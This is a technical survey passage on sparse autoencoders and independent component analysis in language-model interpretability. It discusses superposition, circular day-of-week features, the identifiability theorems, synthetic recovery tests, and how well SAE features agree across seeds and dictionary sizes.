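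Such inputs may be extremely rare. With 400 independent features, each active 1% of the time, and a width of 30, fewer than one input in 10¹⁶ has more than 30 active features. For these features, the argument shows that a nonlinear encoder is better, but not that the difference is noticeable. If at most k features are ever active and their directions are always linearly independent, the proof doesn't apply. A linear encoder would still have to satisfy the condition in step 1 on every input. That seems unlikely, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

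Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold with eight latent variables, all relevant to the task, 64 classes and layer widths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They compared a linear encoder with a nonlinear one with three hidden layers of 128 units. The nonlinear encoder predicted the class probabilities more accurately at every width below eight, and both were almost perfect at eight and ten. This pattern held for exponential, Gaussian and spherical latent variables, but none of these distributions produces exact zeros.

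Mixing can still be linear under superposition if the task depends only on a compressed version of the latent variables. Suppose W* = U*A*, where A* has 16 columns and eight rows. The class then depends on 16 latent variables, but only through the eight numbers in A*z. A layer of width eight can represent these numbers linearly, and its matrix A maps the same vectors to zero as A* does. If A* satisfies the spark condition at level k, so does A, and each activation vector determines all 16 latent variables as long as at most k are non-zero.

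In an experiment with 16 latent variables in eight dimensions and one to three variables active at a time, sparse optimization with the learned mixing matrix A recovered the variables' values almost perfectly. A linear decoder explained only about half of their variance, as expected with half as many dimensions as variables. Dictionary learning without access to A reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 with the true values when one variable was active, and did worse with two or three. Zhou and Klindt used a linear encoder throughout, so the experiment tests whether sparse coding can recover the variables, not whether training produces linear mixing.

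This account of superposition differs from the usual one, in which the task needs every feature separately and the network packs them into too few dimensions. Under the usual account, n′ exceeds m and the best encoder is generically nonlinear. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues couldn't show this nonlinearity, because its encoder h = Wx is linear by design. For a language model's last layer, linearity depends on whether the log odds of the next token vary in more than d independent ways, which these experiments don't measure.

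Zhou and Klindt also give conditions under which features align with single neurons, so that there is no superposition. The layer must have exactly as many neurons as latent variables, activations must be non-negative, and training must favour low total activity. The proof also assumes exponentially distributed latent variables. With ReLU outputs, only three of ten runs came close to this alignment after a million updates, but all ten did with a moderate penalty on large weights.

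### Circular features

Some features of language models seem to need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE entries with similar directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Some groups represented the days of the week or the months of the year as points on a circle, in calendar order.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the paper measures how close each group of sparse autoencoder features comes to meeting them. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility.

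The circles also affect what some models do. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Which day is two days after Monday?" They moved the representation of "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything else in the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector for that token. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so finding a circle in a model doesn't prove that the model can use it.

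A circle doesn't contradict linear mixing in the narrow sense. A point at angle θ contributes

cos θ a₁ + sin θ a₂

which is a linear mixture of two features, cos θ and sin θ. These are dependent, because their squares add up to one. Engels and colleagues agree that circular features are linear in the sense of lying in a low-dimensional subspace. They propose replacing each term sᵢaᵢ with a matrix times a small vector of feature values, much as in independent subspace analysis. If we insist on the angle itself as the single feature, however, the mixing is nonlinear. No continuous one-dimensional code could replace the circle, because it would have to separate 1 degree from 359 degrees.

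Circles can also arise from correlated one-dimensional features. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites earlier work on this, including the paper by Prieto and colleagues. Suppose there are seven features, one for each day, and the covariance between two of them depends only on how many days apart they are. Each row of the covariance matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, so the principal components are waves around the week. If neighbouring days are the most strongly correlated, the slowest waves, cos(2πj/7) and sin(2πj/7) for day j, usually have the largest variance apart from the constant component. A network that keeps these two components places the days on a circle without representing a continuous angle.

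Gupta and colleagues tested whether points between the days on the circle have any meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved the representation of a day around the circle at an early layer and measured the change in later activations. The changes were small near each of the seven days and large in between, as if the model had seven separate states. Weekday words in the output caused only part of this effect.

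Time of day does not seem to fill the gaps between days on the circle, which would place late Monday between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had found shifts in this direction, and Gupta and colleagues reproduced them. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the circle, in the direction that separates early from late times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

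If the days of the week are separate states, seven on-off features with directions in one plane describe them, and the mixing is linear. But the features are far from independent, because usually only one of the seven is active. Neither reading of the circle gives features that are both linearly mixed and independent.

In the same paper, Gupta and colleagues measured additivity directly. They took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a day of the week and replaced that day with each of the other six. If each day has a constant effect, the preceding text should shift all seven representations by the same vector. Before any correction, representations of the same day were scattered across excerpts, with a typical distance of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced this to 0.23. Within this plane, the shared shift therefore accounts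 for about seven eighths of the variance in a day's representation across excerpts. A constant effect is a good approximation for days, but not exact.

They also used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". If the model represented an even split by adding the two days' vectors with equal weights, the sum would point midway between them. The activations stayed close to one day's direction and were 21–27% closer to the centre than for prompts that expressed no uncertainty. This fits a single feature whose value falls as confidence falls, but not a sum of two partly active features.

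### Normalization

Normalization is a built-in source of nonlinearity in language models. Before each main block of computation, a typical model divides the activation vector by a measure of its size. Even if the vector is a linear mixture h = As when it reaches this step, each feature's contribution afterwards also depends on all the other features. For example, if k features are active with value 1 and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the activation vector has length √k. Scaling it to length one reduces each contribution from 1 to 1/√k.

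This departure may be modest when many features are active. If 40 independent features are active on average, the number active has a standard deviation of about six, which changes the scale by about 8%. Normalization multiplies the whole vector by one number, so the directions stay the same but the scaled feature values become dependent. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar effect in web text, where the context changed the size of the seven-day pattern as well as its position.

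Researchers can avoid the division by analysing activations before normalization, but the mixing may still be nonlinear because earlier blocks computed their outputs from normalized vectors.

### The error that sparse autoencoders leave

If activations were exact sums of sparse features, the right dictionary and codes would reconstruct them perfectly, but trained SAEs always leave some error. Shi and colleagues call the unexplained part "dark matter" and include a residual term in their notation for noise or for structure the model misses.

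An SAE's reconstruction error can have a regular structure even when the mixing is exactly linear. Klindt and colleagues note that a common sparsity penalty makes SAEs underestimate feature values. For a single feature with value s and a direction of length one, minimizing (s − z)² + λz gives the code z = s − λ/2 when s > λ/2, so the error is λ/2 times the feature's direction. This error is predictable from h, but it comes from the penalty rather than from nonlinear mixing.

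Nelson and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic sparse linear mixtures and on activations from Pythia-160M. SAEs with single-layer encoders had larger errors on the synthetic data, so a large error alone is not evidence of nonlinear mixing. Refining the codes in several steps removed almost all of the error on the synthetic data but left most of it on Pythia-160M, so a weak encoder is unlikely to explain all of the error on real activations. The remaining error could still occur with linear mixing if Pythia-160M has more than 4,096 features or more than 40 active at a time, or if training found a poor dictionary.

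A curved feature would leave a more specific pattern. Suppose a feature takes every position on a circle equally often and an SAE may use only one dictionary entry at a time. With eight evenly spaced entries, the average squared error is 5% of the squared radius. With 16 entries it is 1.3%, and with 32 it is 0.3%. The error shrinks as the dictionary grows but never reaches zero. If two entries may be active at once, four entries at right angles reconstruct every point exactly. Engels and colleagues expect sparsity penalties to favour many entries over this smaller set, because the penalty is higher when two entries are active. So an SAE could keep adding entries as its dictionary grows, even though the feature fits exactly in a plane.

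## What sparse autoencoders recover, in theory and in trained models

An SAE could return the wrong directions even if a network's activations met every assumption of the uniqueness theorem, because the SAE's objective differs from the one ICA would use.

### The SAE objective and the ICA likelihood

An SAE with a sparsity penalty minimizes the average of

‖h − Dz − c‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ, where z = σ(Uh + b)

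over many activation vectors. A TopK SAE has a fixed limit on active entries instead of the second term.

A standard way to fit ICA is maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameters that make the observed data most probable. With as many sources as dimensions, A has an inverse W, and the log-likelihood of one activation vector is

log p(h) = Σⱼ log pⱼ(yⱼ) + log |det W|

where y = Wh contains the estimated sources and pⱼ is the density that the model assumes for source j. On average over the data, the negative log-likelihood equals

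H(h) + I(y) + Σⱼ KL(qⱼ‖pⱼ)

The first term is the entropy of h, which doesn't depend on W. The second is the mutual information among the estimated sources, which is zero only if they are independent, so maximum likelihood penalizes dependence directly. The third measures how far each source's actual distribution qⱼ is from the assumed pⱼ.

With more sources than dimensions, many codes can produce the same h, and the likelihood adds up the contributions of all of them. If each neuron has a little Gaussian noise with variance v, then

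p(h) = ∫ N(h; As, vI) Πⱼ pⱼ(sⱼ) ds

where N is the Gaussian density with mean As. Suppose that we keep only the single most probable code instead of the whole integral, and assume that every source has a density proportional to exp(−s/β) for s ≥ 0. Apart from constants, the negative log-likelihood is then proportional to

min over s of ‖h − As‖² + (2v/β) Σⱼ sⱼ

This is the SAE objective with λ = 2v/β, except that an SAE computes the code with a one-layer encoder instead of searching for the best one. A penalized SAE therefore roughly approximates ICA with exponential sources.

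The approximation drops the term for independence. The penalty depends only on the total size of the code, so it is the same whether two entries are active independently or always together. In the earlier example, "blue" and "square" are independent and each has the value 1 on 10% of images. If their directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the correct two-entry dictionary has an average penalty of 0.2. Adding a third entry for blue squares lowers it to 0.194, although the three entries are dependent. The third entry also lowers the average squared error of a TopK SAE with k = 1 from 0.01 to zero.

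| | ICA by maximum likelihood | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Whole distribution of h | Squared error on each h |
| Sparsity | Only through the assumed source densities | A penalty or a limit on active entries |
| Independence | Dependence lowers the likelihood | No term |
| Code | All codes that fit h, weighted by probability | One code from a one-layer encoder |
| Number of features | Likelihood can compare different numbers | The user chooses it |

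### What theorems about SAEs establish

Cui and colleagues asked whether the best possible SAE recovers the features of a toy model. They assumed that the features are independent and identically distributed, and that the SAE has no offsets or sparsity penalty, has at least as many entries as there are features, and uses one matrix as both encoder and decoder. Their first theorem states that the true directions minimize the loss when they form antipodal pairs or regular polygons.

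The codes can still be wrong. In one of their examples, feature 1 has its own dimension, while features 2 and 3 are an antipodal pair. The feature values (0.5, 1, 0.8) give h = (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs h perfectly, but in it feature 2, the strongest feature, is weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 is zero.

The theorem seems too strong for polygons. With three directions at 120 degrees, an input on which two features have the value 1 gives an activation vector of length 1, but an SAE with the true weights reconstructs a vector of length 1/2. Slightly larger weights would reduce this error by more than they would increase the error on inputs with one active feature, so the true weights are not optimal if features sometimes occur together.

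Two more theorems cover the limit as S approaches 1, where almost every non-zero input has a single active feature. If no two directions have a positive dot product, and the SAE has exactly as many entries as there are features, the true directions are the only optimum and the codes are correct. The dot-product condition is restrictive because a d-dimensional space can contain at most 2d such directions. For a layer of width 768, the result covers at most 1,536 features.

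*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) assumes exact linear mixing, non-negative features, directions of length one, and a probability of at least S that any given feature is zero. It does not assume that the features are independent. It then approximates the squared error by counting only inputs with one active feature. By the paper's own bound, this is reliable only if the average number of active features per input is well below one.

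The simplified loss is zero exactly when the SAE reproduces every feature direction (aᵢ = Dσ(Uaᵢ) for all i). Tang and colleagues point out that this can happen without any dictionary entry lying along a true feature, and give an example with four features. A simple case is an SAE with two opposite dictionary entries for each of any d perpendicular axes. With a ReLU and no sparsity penalty, it reconstructs every vector perfectly, whatever the features are.

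This SAE usually has d active entries, so a sparsity rule would exclude it. If only one entry may be active, perfect reconstruction of aᵢ requires an entry along aᵢ. The result shows that reconstruction error alone does not identify features, so any identification has to come from the sparsity rule.

Training can also stop at a poor solution. In another example from Tang and colleagues, one entry responds to two perpendicular features and returns their average, while a second entry never activates. Small changes to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, do not reduce the loss. Solutions like this exist for many ways of grouping features into shared entries.

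*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves that a modified training algorithm aligns at least one dictionary entry with every feature after a constant number of steps. The theorem assumes that each activation vector contains at most a fixed number of features, that the features' directions are random, and that the features occur about equally often.

The guarantee requires a very wide SAE. With 384 features, three equally strong features in each vector, and entries active on 1% of inputs, the required width is about 384 × 100³ = 384 million entries. Experiments in the same paper needed no more than three entries per feature. The proof treats entries as learning separately, so many of them can learn the same feature. In ordinary training, once an entry has learned a feature, the remaining error no longer contains it, so other entries tend to learn different features.

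### Tests with known features

SAEs can miss the true features even when all four premises of the uniqueness argument hold. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activation vectors from 3,200 independent sparse features with random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. To match the data, they gave each SAE 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones.

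When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, which applies its limit to a whole batch instead of each input, only three features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary entry. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%.

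The distribution of these vectors determines every direction. In 100 dimensions, the fourth cumulant alone is generally enough to determine the directions of up to about 44,000 features, so the failures come from the SAEs, their training or the amount of data. Limited data could explain some of the missing rare features, since the rarest were active on about three vectors in a million. The test is also difficult because, with k = 20 active features among J = 3,200, k log(J/k) is about 100, the number of dimensions, so the feature values might be hard to find even if the directions were known.

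Song and colleagues ran an easier test, with 16 features in eight dimensions and three active at a time. They matched SAE entries one to one with the true features and averaged the absolute cosine similarities. A TopK SAE scored 0.97 and a ReLU SAE scored 0.63. The ReLU score is close to chance, because the nearest of 16 random directions in eight dimensions typically has an absolute cosine similarity of nearly 0.7 with a given feature. The average similarity between independently trained TopK SAEs was also about 0.97.

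SAEs with a hard limit on active entries also did well in a test by Tang and colleagues with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. TopK and BatchTopK each recovered about 85% of the features at a cosine of at least 0.95, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. However, this test compared the features with encoder weights, which need not point along the feature directions even when the decoder is correct. BatchTopK succeeded in this test, which had 1.3 features per dimension, but failed in the one by Korznikov and colleagues, which had 32. This suggests that the difficulty of the data matters as well as the SAE's design.

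### Agreement between training runs

Researchers often train several SAEs on the same language model activations and compare them. An early report, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), described training as robust to the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. In those experiments, the seed also changed the sample of text.

Later work found much less agreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the starting weights, keeping the data in the same order. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 entries, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their entries, and SAEs with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When one Pythia-160M SAE was compared with eight others, about 35% of its entries still had no counterpart in any of them. Overlap fell with larger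 dictionaries and more active entries, and rose with longer training.

Entries without a counterpart could still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well in an automatic test.

Song and colleagues reported an agreement of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries on Pythia-160M, which seems to contradict the 30% figure, but the two numbers measure different things:

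| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of entries that pass a test | Average similarity of matched entries |
| Weights compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder |
| Requirement | Same partner in both comparisons, and both cosines at least 0.7 | None |
| Model for the quoted result | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M |
| Dictionary size | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Choice of settings | Fixed, with separate tests of variations | Those with the highest agreement |

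With an average cosine similarity of 0.80, anywhere from a third to all of the pairs could be above 0.7. The average would be about 0.80, for example, if a third of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest were just below 0.7. Song and colleagues found that 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so their SAEs did agree closely on most entries. The average rose with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest entries to 0.96 for the most common. The chance level in 768 dimensions is only about 0.15, so 0.80 is strong evidence of similarity.

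Neither measure tests for identical directions. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and two features that far apart count as different under the uniqueness theorem.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, 64 of them active at a time. For each entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an entry with a cosine of at least 0.7. They called entries stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares SAE designs with similar numbers of active entries:

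| SAE | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found the opposite, and they attribute the lower score of their ReLU SAEs to many rarely active entries, which pull down an average over the whole dictionary.

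Unstable entries in the TopK SAEs were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments or punctuation. Removing them hardly affected reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones to offset the difference in frequency.

More training data reduces the disagreement but has not removed it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of entries with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's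 at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that training has settled on a dictionary.

### Larger dictionaries

If the ICA model held, a dictionary that is too small would omit or merge features, and enlarging it would reveal new ones until it reached the correct size. Leask and colleagues observed the first part of this pattern. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and added entries from the larger SAEs to the smaller ones. Reconstruction usually improved when the added entry resembled nothing in the smaller SAE, but usually worsened when it had a close counterpart there, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

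These results show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but they don't rule out a complete one or show what the correct size is. Some entries in larger dictionaries resembled several entries in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". This could mean that the larger dictionaries were too large, or that the sparsity rule had started to favour combinations while other features were still missing.

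The decomposition of the "Einstein" entry is also weaker evidence against atomic features than it appears, because it concerns the entry's direction, not its values. Under the ICA theorem, three independent features can have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so a feature can be a separate source even if its direction is the sum of two others. A network might likewise store "Einstein" as a separate feature near "scientist" because the two are related. Evidence that the entry is a combination would have to show that its values depend on those of its supposed parts.

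Some layers give more stable results across dictionary sizes. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs trained on networks that process chemical structures. In the first layer, entries in a dictionary eight times the layer's width had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with their closest matches in a dictionary twice that size. The smaller dictionary's directions persisted in the larger one, but the comparison doesn't show what the larger one's additional entries represent.

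### What disagreement can mean

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, SAEs trained on a full sample and on a fixed fraction of it converge to the same dictionary as the amount of data grows. The two SAEs must have the same objective, the losses on both samples must approach the loss on the full distribution, training must find the best solution, and that solution must be unique. If the dictionaries still differed with unlimited data, at least one assumption would be false. The network could still have a unique set of features, because the uniqueness assumption is about the SAE objective.

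The synthetic experiments show that SAEs can disagree even when the data have a unique answer. In the 16-feature test, the data met the conditions for unique sparse codes, but independently trained ReLU SAEs agreed no better with each other than with the true features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between their SAEs to the objective's many local optima, and the poor solutions that Tang and colleagues describe are consistent with this.

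The wrong dictionary size can have the same effect. When Song and colleagues gave TopK SAEs 160 entries for 80 features, the average similarity was 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 between runs. Several entries could represent the same feature, and different runs produced different ones. With 80 entries for 800 features, the two figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Agreement between runs can therefore underestimate how well each SAE has recovered the features.

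Gerasimov and colleagues found a third possible cause of this instability. In GPT-2, the unstable entries occupied a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and this subspace was similar across runs. They reproduced the effect with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but entries in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

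The 20 directions may still have been identifiable. The spark condition fails with so many directions in one plane, but ICA can still identify them if the features are independent and non-Gaussian. The synthetic features nearly met this requirement, but they were not fully independent because exactly eight were active on every input. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the missing directions by grouping the inputs on which only one unstable entry was active, so the activations contained information about these directions that the SAEs had not used.

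### What agreement can mean

An estimator can also give the same wrong answer on every run, as PCA does when the true directions overlap. Likewise, an SAE that reliably merges "dog" and "poodle" in the way described earlier would give matching results across seeds.

SAEs can resemble each other simply because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed, so similarities between SAEs for neighbouring layers may partly reflect their common starting weights. As a control, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose dictionary directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. If two such SAEs began with the same directions and moved as far as allowed in unrelated ways, matching entries would still have a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which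 helps show how large the effect of shared starting weights could be.

The same control is a warning about the usual tests of SAE quality. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with this nearly frozen version and with SAEs that had completely frozen encoders or decoders. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 entries. The baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on four standard measures:

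| Measure | Baselines | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one attribute without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The nearly frozen SAEs could hardly have found the true directions. If their starting directions were uniformly random, the closest one to a given feature in Gemma 2 2B would typically be about 85 degrees away. An entry could move at most 37 degrees, so it would end up at best 48 degrees from the feature, a cosine of 0.67. Almost no entry could reach even the lenient threshold of 0.7. A dictionary can therefore score high on these measures while containing almost none of the network's features.

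Comparing seeds is a better test here, because nearly frozen SAEs that start from different directions would disagree. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic interpretability scores could still be high, but the share of stable entries collapsed. The agreement for the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on something the network learned. However, this control cannot rule out a bias that appears only when the data have structure, such as a preference for combining related features.

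Even a perfect match in direction doesn't guarantee that an entry detects the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs with 128 entries on a toy model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. For each feature that had an entry with an absolute cosine of at least 0.9, Bal checked whether that entry was active when the feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched entries were never active when their feature was present, compared with two in a well-trained SAE.

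Antipodal pairs explain the failures in the well-trained SAE. If a₂ = −a₁, an entry along a₁ has an absolute cosine of 1 with both features, but its non-negative code responds only to the first. Adding a negative multiple of the entry's direction would still steer the model towards the second feature, but the entry could never be used to monitor it. Song and colleagues also use absolute cosines, so their score can also match an entry to a feature that its code doesn't respond to. The poorly trained SAE also failed because TopK selected other entries with larger values instead of the matched ones.

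### A prediction about changing the text

The ICA model makes a prediction that can be tested without knowing the true features. Changing the collection of text changes how often features occur and which values they take, but A stays the same because it is a property of the network. If the theorem's premises hold for two collections, either one determines A. Both collections should therefore yield the same direction for every feature that varies in both, and neither should yield a direction for a feature that is absent from it.

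To test this, one could train several SAEs with different seeds on each collection, keeping the dictionary size, number of active entries and amount of data the same. For features that are common in both collections, entries from different collections should match as closely as entries from different seeds within one collection. The test covers only common features because SAEs tend to miss rare ones, so a change in frequency alone can determine whether a feature gets an entry.

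A failure would be informative, but it would not show that A had changed. The premises may hold for one collection and not the other, because selecting texts can change which pair of features is independent, as in the example with "cat" and "car". An SAE entry that mixes correlated features would also shift if their correlation changed.

The premises are also unlikely to hold for a collection and its parts at the same time. Suppose that two on-off features are independent in each of two collections, with frequencies p₁ and p₂ in the first and q₁ and q₂ in the second. In an equal mixture of the collections, their covariance is

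(p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂)/4

This is zero only if at least one of the two features is equally common in both collections. All features can therefore be independent in each collection and in the mixture only if at most one feature changes in frequency between the collections. Code and ordinary prose differ in the frequency of far more than one feature, so a prediction that holds for each separately may fail for the mixed collections on which researchers usually train SAEs.

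The available evidence is inconclusive. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two SAEs for Pythia-70M, one trained on RedPajama and the other on the Pile, each with 32,768 entries. It found both similarities and differences, and interpreted them as evidence that SAEs depend strongly on their data. But the Pile SAE had also seen 82 times as many tokens, in much longer passages, and used 16 active entries instead of 32. Any of these differences could reduce agreement even if the mixing matrix A were the same.

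According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *FaithfulSAE* (2025) found that SAEs trained with different seeds agree more when they learn from text generated by the model itself. This text may resemble the model's training data more closely than outside text does. The result concerns agreement within one collection of text, so it does not test whether directions persist across collections.
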